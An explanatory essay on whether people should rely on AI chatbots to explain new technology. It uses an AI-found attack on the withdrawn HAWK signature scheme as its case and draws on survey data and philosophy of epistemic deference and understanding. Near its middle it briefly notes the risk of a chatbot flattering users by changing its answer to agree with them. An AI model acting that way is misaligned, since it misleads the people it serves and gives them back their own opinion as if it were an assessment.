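# Relying on AI to explain a fast-changing technological world

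## What it means to have AI explain new technology

People can now ask an AI system what a new discovery, product, cyberattack or law means. Some type the question into a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, while others read the AI-written summary above a search engine's list of links. In both cases, they learn from AI what the development is, how it works and why it matters. The AI systems used this way make up an AI explanatory layer between people and events.

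Someone who relies on AI explanations every day may stop working out explanations themselves and start accepting the AI's summaries. This would not obviously be a loss, because nobody can work out alone most of what they know, and people take the word of doctors and engineers without embarrassment. Much depends on how often the AI is wrong and what the person wants the explanation for.

### The HAWK case

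On July 28, 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a better attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes prove that a message or website comes from its claimed source. HAWK's designers had entered it in a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in usage costs. Having confirmed the attack, the designers withdrew HAWK the day after publication (The Hacker News, 2026).

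Anthropic announced a second result alongside it, a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic. Live Science covered both on August 7 in *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption systems*, whose headline continues "is your data under threat?"

A reader who sees a headline like that about HAWK might ask a chatbot whether their bank is at risk. A good chatbot would correctly answer no, because HAWK was never in use. That is usually enough for most people, but it gives them very little help in understanding the next headline. To explain the answer themselves, they would need to know what a signature does, what the attack changed, and what would make the answer yes.

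When a browser opens a bank's page, it checks a digital signature to make sure the page is the bank's. The bank makes signatures with a secret key, and anybody can check them with a matching public key. An attacker who works out the secret key can impersonate the bank. If a signature scheme is broken, attackers can therefore forge signatures, but this endangers only people whose bank uses that scheme.

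HAWK's secret key is a simple description of a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its public key is a scrambled description of the same grid, and recovering the simple description from it is supposed to be impractically slow. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's grids that makes this faster. Straznickas and Weis (2026), who wrote up the attack for Anthropic, proved that an attacker can recover the key by solving a standard problem, finding the shortest step between two points of a grid, in only n/2 + 1 dimensions. For HAWK-256, a small version that serves as a challenge for attackers, n is 256, so the problem has 129 dimensions. The work of solving such problems grows exponentially with the dimension, so using a smaller grid reduces it greatly.

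News reports described this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. Cryptographers measure strength by an exponent, so halving it makes a key far more than twice as easy to recover, which a reader with only the summary is likely to miss. The expected number of steps needed to recover a HAWK-256 key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ (so "half" is approximate), which the German article *HAWK-Crash* calculates as about 67 million times less work. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack on HAWK-256 ran in three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If every step takes equally long, the same server would have needed about 28,000 years at the old estimate.

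The larger versions of HAWK are still impractical to attack. The designers could have restored the lost strength by doubling the size of the keys, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that people can still use HAWK securely, but not efficiently enough for it to compete.

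An attack on a scheme that banks do use would change the answer about the bank. NIST has already approved other signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers, including ML-DSA, and *HAWK-Crash* reports that banks and payment firms are testing these in pilot projects. The symmetry is peculiar to HAWK, so the attack does not work on these other schemes. A reader who understands this knows to check which scheme was broken and who signs with it the next time an attack is reported, while a reader who was told only "no" has to ask again.

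### Explanation, understanding, testimony and deference

An explanation is an account of how or why something happens, while a summary is a shortened report of facts or of what somebody wrote. The two overlap, since "no, HAWK was never in use" contains both a verdict and a reason, but a summary can be accurate and explain almost nothing.

Understanding means knowing how the parts of an explanation depend on each other, not just that its conclusion is true. One way to test it is to change a part and ask the person what follows. For example, the bank would be exactly as safe if the model had needed ten hours instead of 60, but it might not be if banks had adopted HAWK the year before. Someone who has only memorized the conclusion cannot tell which of these changes could affect the bank's safety. A person's *own explanation* is therefore one they can produce, apply to a new case and correct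 without help.

Whether an AI wrote an explanation does not determine whether a reader will understand the subject. *Summary of the HAWK attack*, which Claude wrote for a general audience, is about a thousand words long and was posted on a cryptography blog with a warning that it could contain errors. It covers the tidy and scrambled grids, the symmetry, and the difference between breaking HAWK and breaking lattice cryptography. A reader could use it to work out their own explanation of the attack, or could skim it, feel better informed, and remember only the conclusion.

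In philosophy, testimony means learning something by being told it, in speech or in writing. Deference is accepting a claim because a source says so, without judging the reasons for it oneself. The two often go together, but a listener can also weigh the reasons that come with testimony. Being able to explain a result oneself does not eliminate deference. A reader who can explain what halving means still trusts Anthropic and HAWK's designers that the symmetry exists, while judging the rest of the argument independently.

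### Four acts

"Relying on AI" can mean at least four different things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

| Act | A question about HAWK | What the person has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | When did the designers withdraw it? | A date that other sources can confirm |
| Being taught | Why does half the key strength mean millions of times less work? | If the lesson worked, an explanation to use again |
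| Accepting a conclusion | Is my bank at risk? | A belief that rests on the chatbot's word |
| Delegating a decision | Which signature scheme should my company use? | A choice that the chatbot in effect made |

The wording of a question does not determine whether a person is learning, accepting a conclusion or delegating a decision. Someone who asks "Is my bank at risk?" can end up learning if they keep asking why, and someone who asks for a lesson can end up just accepting the answer. Delegating goes further than accepting a conclusion, because a decision depends on what the person cares about as well as on the facts. A company choosing a signature scheme has to weigh speed against caution, and if a chatbot chooses the scheme, it also makes that trade-off for the company.

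A survey on the 2026 US midterm elections gives some idea of how people mix these acts in practice. In October, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that 8% of adults were using chatbots for that purpose. Of these, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood, which is mostly looking things up, and 71% asked whether things they had heard elsewhere were accurate, which invites them to accept the chatbot's verdict. The 40% who asked for suggestions on how to vote, about 3% of all adults, came closest to delegating.

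The distinction also affects how to interpret evidence. An experiment in which people learn less when a chatbot gives them answers is relevant to using AI as a teacher, but it gives little reason not to use AI to look up a date.

### How a chatbot differs from earlier sources

People had other sources of explanation long before AI. An encyclopedia covers the topics its editors chose and gives every reader the same article. A journalist decides which questions to answer and writes for readers in general, who usually cannot write back to ask what a term means. A search engine takes any question, but it traditionally returned a list of pages that the reader had to open and compare.

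A chatbot answers nearly any question immediately. It tailors its answer to the person asking, so a retired teacher and a network engineer can get different explanations of HAWK. It also answers follow-up questions for as long as the person has them. Few people have a friend who is a cryptographer and patient enough to do the same.

These are also the reasons users give. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) found that people who get news from chatbots most often do so for more depth or explanation (42%), followed by speed (39%) and the sense that they can get an answer to any question (35%). Asking follow-up questions was the most common use, also at 42%, and ranked first in 33 of the 45 markets where the survey included the question. The typical user therefore wants more than a shorter version of the news, although 34% did ask for summaries.

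Chatbots also blend many sources into a single account. Some users want this, and 35% in the same survey said they use chatbots to compile stories from different outlets. The practice is spreading to other products. According to Pew Research Center's newsletter *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results*, Apple is partnering with more than 20 news organizations to supply current information to Siri, its AI-powered assistant.

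When a chatbot blends sources, it can hide contradictions between them, as the HAWK story illustrates. On July 29 SC Media published a brief saying that HAWK remained a candidate in NIST's contest. The brief summarized an article in The Hacker News, which was updated later that day to say that the designers had withdrawn. A careful reader who sees both pages in a list of search results notices the contradiction and checks which is newer. A chatbot that merges them into one paragraph may pick the right version or the wrong one, and unless it mentions the conflict, the reader won't know to check.

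Readers can still click through to a chatbot's sources. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents say they always or often do so, while 9% use chatbots for news. That suggests roughly half of these users regularly click through, though the true share may be lower because people tend to report better habits than they have.

### What fast change adds

Rapid technical change means people need more unfamiliar things explained. Hardly anyone outside cryptography, for example, had a reason to think about lattices before the summer of 2026. Rapid change also gives experts less time to check a result and agree on what it means before the public starts asking about it. This is probably the bigger problem for an AI explainer, which depends on what others have already written.

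When The Hacker News first looked into the HAWK attack, Anthropic's public thread announcing it had no replies, and the outlet could find no independent reproduction. Any person or AI explaining the attack then had little to go on beyond the discoverer's account. Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, and its announcement thanked them for helping to verify it but did not say what they had checked. The designers' own confirmation became public when HAWK was withdrawn on July 29. More than a week later, Live Science still described HAWK as under evaluation.

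The AES result was harder to check than the HAWK attack, which researchers could run to see whether it recovered a key. The model took a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, though they were not specialists in cryptography. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck in the field. If discoveries keep arriving faster than people can check them, more explanations will have to describe results that nobody outside the team that found them has confirmed.

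Agreement on how significant a result is can take even longer. "AI defeats in 60 hours what experts could not in two years" was a fair reading of the first announcement, but Leiden University's account in August was more modest. Researchers there had already made progress towards such an attack, and one of them, Daan van Gent, thought in hindsight that they had been missing only one small step. A human reached similar results later the same week. This does not make the first reports false, but a reader who asked only in July would have come away with a more dramatic story than the cryptographers tell.

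### How many people use AI this way

Most people still don't get news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute puts weekly use for news at 10% worldwide in 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% of people call AI their main news source. Use is more common among the young (17% in the youngest age group, 5% in the oldest) and among people who already follow the news closely (18% of the heaviest news consumers, 7% of those who get news once a day). For now, chatbots mostly supplement other sources.

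Sources appear to disagree on whether more Americans are getting news from chatbots. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reported from the Reuters Institute's data that chatbot use for news is not rising in the US or the UK. *Опрос* (2026), from the Russian news agency РИА Новости, reports Pew Research Center figures showing that the share of US adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% in 2025 to 15% in 2026, though only 3% do so often. The two findings are compatible if the growth is among occasional users, whom a question about weekly use tends to miss. By comparison, 63% of US adults get news from television at least sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026).

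People's reliance on AI has clear limits when it comes to big public events. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026), 29% of Americans surveyed said they had mainly learned the results of the November midterms from television, and 1% named chatbots. But an election result is an easy case for older media because every outlet carries it and it needs little explaining, whereas a lattice attack gets less coverage and needs more explanation.

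Many more people use AI to find information than to get news. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half use chatbots, and roughly a quarter do so daily. About 13% use them for news, but about four in ten use them to search for information, and someone who asks what HAWK is could well count that as searching. Six in ten read the AI summaries in search results, so AI explanations reach more people through those summaries than through chatbots. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of AI to get information rose from 11% to 24% in a year across six countries.

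An Israeli survey of 1,226 adults comes closest to measuring how people use AI to explain new technology. It found that 71% of AI users turn to it to understand concepts and 55% for news and current affairs, as ynet reported in *78% שואלים על בריאות, רק 25% כותבים קוד*. Of all respondents, 55% said they read the AI summaries in search engines and go on to other sources, while 28% said they make do with the summary. The 28% figure doesn't separate people who only wanted a date from those who accepted a conclusion without checking it.

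## The case for deferring: no one can explain most of the world alone

The Israelis who make do with a search engine's AI summary may be behaving sensibly. The classic argument for this is in the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). It begins by listing things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short."

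### Hardwig's argument

Suppose a cryptographer has checked that the attack on HAWK works, and a newspaper reader has not. The reader may still have good reasons to believe that the cryptographer has good reasons for her conclusion. Hardwig pointed out that the reader's reasons are odd, because the cryptographer's training and experience show that she is worth listening to but do nothing to show that the attack works. A chain of people taking each other's word therefore has to end with somebody who has the evidence itself. If it does, the reader's belief is much better founded than a guess.

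Hardwig then considered the weakest case, a layperson who has not done the research behind a belief, could not do it, could not judge its quality and might not even understand it. He gave his own belief in relativity as an example, since he had struggled badly with freshman calculus. He argued that such a belief is still rational, because otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society's knowledge grew.

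Hardwig's conclusion is harder to accept: "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself." A talented person could perhaps learn enough to do without any particular expert, but someone who tried this on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Checking up on an expert still means relying on other experts. A layperson may raise some good objections, but it takes an expert to tell which ones are good.

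Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 it wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig argued that either people can know things second-hand, or only the group as a whole knows the result and no individual member does.

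He did allow exceptions. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. When the experts disagree among themselves, the layperson should suspend judgment if possible. Someone who has no way to find out who the experts are cannot rationally defer to anyone.

Hardwig's chain can include go-betweens, such as a family doctor who recommends a cardiologist. A chatbot that summarizes cryptographers' findings is also a go-between. The cryptographers may be mistaken, and the chatbot may misreport them. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from Hardwig's premise that nobody can master every subject. They expect AI to supply more and more of the knowledge that people have to take from others.

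### Replacing one's own reasons

People usually have a view before they ask an expert, and Hardwig's argument doesn't settle what they should do with it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) that the authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on the question, not simply be added to them. She adapted this preemption thesis from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. It applies when a person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out themselves.

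Zagzebski counts even a satellite navigation system as an authority of a limited kind. A driver who accepts its route may still have a hunch that the other road is quicker, but stops giving it weight. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, a reply to reviewers, Zagzebski (2017) explained that the reasons an authority replaces still count towards other beliefs. If the driver remembers roadworks on the other road, that memory no longer counts towards the driver's belief about which route is fastest, but it is still a good reason to expect noise there.

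Zagzebski has two arguments for trusting authorities, and only one carries over easily to AI. The first, as Baril describes it in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of that name, begins with self-trust. People have to trust their own faculties, since they cannot check them without using them. Other people have similar faculties, so consistency requires trusting them too, and some of them are better placed to find the truth. This is a poor argument for trusting a chatbot, because its workings are not much like a person's faculties.

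The other argument, from Raz, relies on track records rather than on any likeness. If a source is right more often than I am, I can match its record by always following it. Each time I overrule it, I am more likely to worsen my record than to improve it.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, extends this reasoning to AI systems that have proved more reliable than their users in some field, a view he calls AI Preemptionism. In its favor, he notes that an AI doesn't get tired and can improve faster than a human expert, and that it may not matter whether the AI has beliefs. He nevertheless rejects the view and argues for treating the AI's answer as one reason among others. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that an AI can function as an authority because its users are in much the same position as laypeople facing an expert.

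Lange also lists freedom from social and economic pressure among the attractions of AI, but this is less convincing because companies build and sell chatbots. When somebody asks Claude about HAWK, the answer comes from the company that announced the attack. That doesn't make the answer wrong, but Hardwig gives this kind of stake as one reason for refusing to defer.

### The arithmetic of disagreement

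To check the track-record argument with numbers, suppose an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a reader answers 70% correctly. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the reader is. Only the AI is right on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of questions, and only the reader is right on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right about 79% of the time (0.27/(0.27 + 0.07)). A reader who always keeps their own answer scores 70%, one who tosses a coin over each disagreement scores 80%, and one who always follows the AI scores 90%.

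Now suppose the question is about something that happened yesterday. Little has been written about it, so the AI's reliability falls to 60% while the reader's stays at 70%. Only the AI is right on 18% of questions, and only the reader is right on 28%. The AI is therefore right in just 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or about 39%, of disagreements, so the reader should now favor their own answer.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the reader right | Both wrong | AI right when they disagree |
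|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 90%, reader 70%, independent errors | 630 | 270 | 70 | 30 | 79% |
| AI 60%, reader 70%, independent errors | 420 | 180 | 280 | 120 | 39% |
| AI 90%, reader 70%, shared errors | 675 | 225 | 25 | 75 | 90% |

The reversal depends on the reader still being right 70% of the time, which is optimistic for most people. A network engineer might manage that on a new attack. Someone who has never heard of lattices is probably close to the 50% they would get by guessing, so they would still do better relying on an AI that is right 60% of the time.

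Zagzebski can accept the reversal, because an AI that is less reliable than the reader on a question is not an authority for that reader on it. A chatbot could then be an authority on last year's cryptography but not on yesterday's, and the reader has to know which case applies. The size of the gap in reliability also matters. In *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, Jäger (2022) says that we would not normally call a source that is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. If their errors are independent, then when they disagree and one of them is right, it is the source only 53% of the time.

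In practice, readers and chatbots often share errors because they draw on the same reports. Anyone who read the July 29 brief that still listed HAWK as a candidate would have made the same mistake as a chatbot that relied on it. In the last row of the table, which illustrates shared errors, each party is as reliable as in the first row, but they are both wrong at once on 75 questions instead of 30.

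Sharing errors doesn't change which of the two to follow. The AI alone is still right on 200 more questions than the reader alone, because that difference depends only on their overall reliability. But sharing errors does change how much the reader learns from comparing answers. With independent errors, the AI's answer is 95% likely to be right when the reader agrees with it and 79% likely when the reader disagrees. In the last row it is 90% likely either way, so the reader's own opinion adds no information, as the preemption thesis requires.

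If the errors are independent, then, the numbers support following the AI's answer while still using one's own view to judge how sure to be. The degree of certainty matters because people can also suspend judgment, a point the philosopher Arnon Keren raised against Zagzebski. Someone who thinks holding a false belief is five times as bad as holding a true one is good should accept an answer that is 90% likely to be right, but not one that is 79% likely. Zagzebski replied that an authority can also call a question inconclusive, and that a person does best by following it then too. She conceded that someone who hates falsehood more than they love truth could reasonably withhold belief more often.

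### An interpreter for laypeople

Suppose a software vendor tells the owner of a small clinic that the attack on HAWK has made her system unsafe, and offers to replace it. She couldn't judge this claim herself, even after a weekend of reading about lattices. A chatbot could tell her that HAWK was never in use and suggest she ask the vendor which signature scheme her system uses.

She is still deferring, but to a source that earns no commission on the sale, and she has a question whose answer she can follow. Hardwig thought that a layperson's questions could expose only the more obvious quacks. A chatbot that suggests better questions could help her expose a few more. It is useful here if it improves on the vendor's word alone, even if it isn't as good as a cryptographer.

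Marchal and colleagues suggest that future AI agents could be "epistemic levelers" for people dealing with lawyers, doctors or financial brokers. An agent could translate jargon, check advice for conflicts of interest and suggest questions during the consultation. The paper doesn't test this forecast. They also warn that current models can sound authoritative while making things up, in which case the clinic owner would avoid relying on a biased adviser but get false information instead.

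People already defer to machines without much worry. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of calculators and argues that legitimate authority depends on sufficiently understanding what the technology does. Most people know what a calculator does, but someone who asks a chatbot about HAWK may not know whether it has searched today's news or is answering from older training data.

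Deferring also saves time. A nurse who accepts a chatbot's account of HAWK can spend the evening learning how a new drug on her ward works, which she needs to understand for herself. Hardwig wrote that he chose where to be intellectually independent, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without deferring on other subjects. But people may not use the time they save to understand something else.

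### When the authority is wrong

A person who always follows one source takes on its mistakes and may also lose the ability to notice them. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that people raised among extremists will choose extremists as their authorities. Under preemption, they would then set aside the doubts that might have led them out of extremism. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because it can shape what its users see and shows fewer signs of hesitation than a human expert would.

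Zagzebski replies that people can stop treating a source as an authority when it says something outrageous, as when a doctor prescribes an absurd number of pills. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption but thinks this reply fails, because if the patient's own medical reasons no longer count, she can't use them to reject the doctor's authority. He compares her to someone who has learned that a red lamp is shining on an object. However red the object looks, its appearance is no evidence that the lamp is off.

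Grundmann would limit preemption to reasons from within the expert's field. The patient can still reason that she would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors wrote them. She can also reject advice that contradicts itself or conflicts with another science. Even laypeople can outweigh an expert if enough of them independently reach the same answer. Grundmann imagines 1,000 such people, each barely better than chance, against an expert who is right 90% of the time. If each person is right 51% of the time, 55 of them would be enough.

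A reader could use the same method to check a chatbot's claim that every bank must replace its digital signatures tonight. They could notice that no bank or newspaper was saying so, even if they knew nothing about lattices. But the method works poorly in the first days after a discovery, when other experts may be silent only because they haven't looked yet. It also fails for anyone who relies on the same chatbot to learn what other experts think.

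Grundmann accepts a similar result for isolated communities. On his view, a patient with one doctor and no outside information could rationally believe that she should take 4,000 pills an hour. He rightly replies that rational beliefs are sometimes false, but the example is also a good reason not to get all one's information from a single AI.

Some experimental evidence counts against unquestioning deference. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who stayed engaged with the reasoning. A preemptionist can answer that if the AI was less reliable than those people at the task, they should never have treated it as an authority. That is a fair defense, but it gives little guidance to people who don't know how reliable their AI is.

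### When the reader has evidence the AI lacks

Preemption can also discard good evidence. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who carefully planned a long flight at 9,500 feet when he was a trainee pilot. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński obeyed. The instructor knew the route by heart, but he had probably not considered Bocheński's calculations, which may have been sound.

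Grundmann replies that an expert has usually taken the layperson's evidence into account already. He imagines a pupil who learns from Einstein's physics that two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another. She would conclude otherwise from everyday experience, but Einstein had that experience too. If she weighs it against his conclusion, she counts it twice and moves away from the better judgment.

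This argument applies only if the pupil has no reason to think that she holds evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside his field, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer. Grundmann thinks laypeople facing experts usually meet these conditions. In *To preempt or not to preempt*, Lackey rejects any general policy, whether it is to always replace one's own reasons with the authority's word or to always add that word to them.

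People who consult a chatbot often fail the first condition, because they ask about their own symptoms, contracts or computers, and the chatbot has only the facts they type in. A preemptionist can address this by borrowing an idea from Lange, who suggests giving the AI any reasons it may have missed and asking for a new assessment. Once the AI has all the reader's evidence, the reader can defer to it without wasting any. This assumes that the AI weighs the new evidence properly. Marchal and colleagues list flattery among the risks of personalized AI, and a chatbot that changes its answer to agree with the reader only repeats the reader's own opinion.

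People may want to understand an answer as well as believe it. Grundmann recommends that laypeople first accept the expert's answer, then practice reasoning towards it. They can stop deferring once they regularly reach the same answers as the expert through their own reasoning.

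## The case for building one's own explanations

A person can follow the first half of Grundmann's advice, accepting the expert's answer, and never get to the second half. A reader who accepts that her bank is safe from the attack on HAWK has a true belief from a good source, but may have no idea why it is true. Several philosophers think she lacks something valuable that even a perfectly reliable source couldn't simply give her.

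### What a true summary can leave out

In *Understanding Why* (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding as a set of abilities. On her account, someone who understands why p is true, where q is the reason, believes both p and that q is the reason for it. They can normally follow another person's explanation of p, give one in their own words, work out p from q, and supply q when given p. They can normally also do the last two in a similar case.

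For the HAWK reader, p is that the attack doesn't endanger her bank, and q is that her bank doesn't sign anything with HAWK. Anyone who reads a chatbot's answer with some attention can probably follow the explanation, but putting it in one's own words is harder. A reader who has seen the roughly true summary that the attack halved HAWK's key strength may wrongly tell a friend that keys are now only twice as easy to recover.

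The similar case is even harder. If somebody broke the signature scheme ML-DSA, which some banks are testing, she would have to work out that only customers of banks that had started using it were in danger. If she heard instead that a bank had urgently replaced its signing keys, she would have to think of a likely reason, such as that someone had stolen the old keys or broken the scheme.

These abilities come in degrees. The same reader might cope with ML-DSA but go wrong on the cipher AES. Ciphers keep messages secret, so an attacker who breaks one can read the bank's messages, but that doesn't let the attacker sign as the bank.

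Michael Lynch's *Understanding and Coming to Understand* draws a similar contrast with an example borrowed from Plato, a traveler who asks the way to the Greek city of Larissa. You might look up the route on your phone, remember it from last year, or be able to explain how the terrain makes some roads impassable even though they look good on the map. Lynch counts all of these as knowledge, but he reserves "understanding" for the explanation, because it requires a grasp of what depends on what. If a road is closed, someone who knows the terrain can suggest another way without having to look again, as someone who only looked up the route would.

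In an interview with DW, Lynch said that the facts people get from their devices are incredibly useful, but that lists of facts leave out the hows and whys. This is less true of chatbots, which will explain why when asked. Lynch's deeper claim is that coming to understand something is a creative act, because the connections are new to the person who makes them, even though others may already know them. If that is right, a person who has been given an explanation still has to make the connections to understand it.

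### Whether testimony can pass on understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether one person can pass understanding to another by telling them things. Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, calls those who think so optimists and those who deny it pessimists. Both sides accept that people can learn ordinary facts this way, such as that a meeting is off. Hills and Zagzebski are both pessimists. Zagzebski also thinks an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons. Her two views are compatible, because a driver can follow a navigation system without hesitation and never understand the roads.

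Pessimists cite the example of someone who learns that faulty wiring burned a house down but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. This person knows the cause but doesn't seem to understand the event. Hazlett is unconvinced, because he thinks the person could just as naturally say they understand why the house burned down but not how the fire started. Part of this dispute is about what "understand" means, and Hills's tests avoid that question. The person couldn't say whether the house would have burned if the power had been off, and that is a real gap whether or not we call it a lack of understanding.

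Pessimists also argue that understanding is an intellectual achievement, while something a person merely hears from someone else cannot be one. Optimists reject both claims. If you come home to a shredded pillow and find the dog chewing a scrap of it, you understand what happened immediately and without effort. Learning from experts, though, can be hard work. Listeners have to grasp the concepts, figure out what the speaker means and decide whether to believe it. A reader told that the HAWK attack needs only n/2 + 1 dimensions, for example, has to work to understand the claim before she can judge it.

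Kenneth Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* (2015) defends the optimists for what he calls easy understanding, which includes understanding simple, everyday information and complex information that is easy for a particular expert. A cryptographer who hears that HAWK's grids have a symmetry may see at once why the keys are weaker, while most people could only repeat the fact. This seems right, but the pessimists still have a good point about new technology, because most of what people hear about it is not easy for them. A chatbot can help by breaking a hard explanation into steps that are each easy for the person asking, but that person still has to connect the steps.

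It might also matter whether the chatbot understands what it explains. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, argues that people can gain understanding from speakers who have none when the speakers convey the explanation through a theory or some other representation. A museum guide who recites a good account of how a steam engine works could leave a visitor understanding the engine better than the guide does.

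DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, reaches the compatible conclusion that language models can support a person's understanding as tools, but understand nothing themselves and can't be part of a group that understands something together. He thinks they fail all three accounts of understanding he tests them against, including Hills's. If abilities are what counts, it is now hard to believe that a model that found the symmetry in HAWK understands nothing. But Hills also requires belief, and philosophers still argue about whether language models believe anything. On Malfatti's view, the HAWK reader doesn't need to wait for them to settle that question.

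### When an explanation feels clear

People often can't tell when they haven't understood something. In *The seductions of clarity*, C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes understanding from the feeling of clarity that tends to come with it. People use this feeling to manage their time, thinking while they are confused and stopping once the matter seems clear. Anything that produces the feeling without the understanding will therefore make them stop too early.

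Nguyen attributes this to necessity rather than laziness. He agrees with Hardwig that nobody can understand the world alone, and thinks people have to take shortcuts. Almost every investigation leaves more questions to ask, so they need some quick signal for when to stop.

Part of clarity is ease, and psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement when it is familiar or in a more legible font. Nguyen thinks this habit is reasonable, because subjects usually feel easy to people who have experience with them. Chatbots weaken that connection because they write about technical subjects, such as lattices, as smoothly as everyday ones. The ease of reading an answer is therefore a poor sign of how well the reader knows the subject.

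How much this harms her depends on what she wants. Nguyen cites Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who calculated that trusting what feels easy works well as long as most statements a person encounters are true. If she only wants true beliefs, she can rely on that feeling when the chatbot is accurate enough. Accuracy helps less if she wants to understand, because a summary can be true and pleasant to read and still leave her unable to say what would change the answer.

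Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and the simple scores that institutions use to rank things. A conspiracy theorist can explain any event in seconds and feels powerful doing it, so feeling able to explain things doesn't prove that one understands them. Nguyen adds that people can cause this harm without intending it. An excellent pastry shop makes it harder to eat well, though the baker only wants to make good pastries. Similarly, a company that trains a chatbot to leave its users satisfied could lead them to stop asking questions too soon.

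The philosopher J.D. Trout, whom Nguyen discusses, recommends ignoring the feeling and checking whether an explanation makes good predictions. Nguyen thinks this is fine for science but asks too much of people making everyday decisions. Checking predictions also works only in subjects where mistakes become visible. Engineers with a bad theory of bridges find out when their bridges fall down, but the HAWK reader's bank will be fine whether or not she understands why, so nothing will alert her to a mistake.

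Nguyen offers all this as a plausible hypothesis and calls for more experiments. Even if he is right about the feeling, researchers would still need to show that chatbots produce more false clarity than newspapers or confident friends do.

### Scientists and their tools

Experts may have the same problem. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett reviewed proposals for using AI to summarize the literature, stand in for human participants, analyze data and help judge papers. They warned that these tools could make scientists believe they understood more than they did.

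They described three such illusions. In an illusion of explanatory depth, scientists think they understand a phenomenon better than they do, perhaps because an AI model predicts it well. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, they think they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit the AI tools. In an illusion of objectivity, they think a tool has no point of view, or includes everyone's, although it reflects its training data and the people who built it. Someone who asks a chatbot five questions about HAWK and feels she has covered the subject may have all three.

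Messeri and Crockett argued by analogy from research on how people think, and didn't measure whether scientists who use AI have these illusions. Long before AI, scientists also relied on work they couldn't explain, as the physicists in Hardwig's example did. But those physicists could ask the colleague who had done the work, whereas AI can produce results that no person can explain.

### The Fields Medal winners' declaration

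Mathematicians faced such a result in September 2026. OpenAI announced on September 8 that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, after thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. The problem asks whether the equations for how fluids move allow a smooth flow to develop a singularity, where a quantity such as speed becomes infinite, and the model proved that they do. OpenAI released a paper and a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

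Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI now solves important problems and can speed up research, according to Vanguardia's *Alertan 25 ganadores de la Medalla Fields del choque entre la IA*. But they objected to companies turning problem-solving into a contest between models. They called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of understanding, in a passage quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*.

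Their complaints were partly practical. Companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has written them up properly, identified the new methods or cited earlier work. Mathematicians also set problems to develop their students' skills, which an AI's answer doesn't do. And new ideas from AI don't advance mathematics unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and fit them into the rest of the subject.

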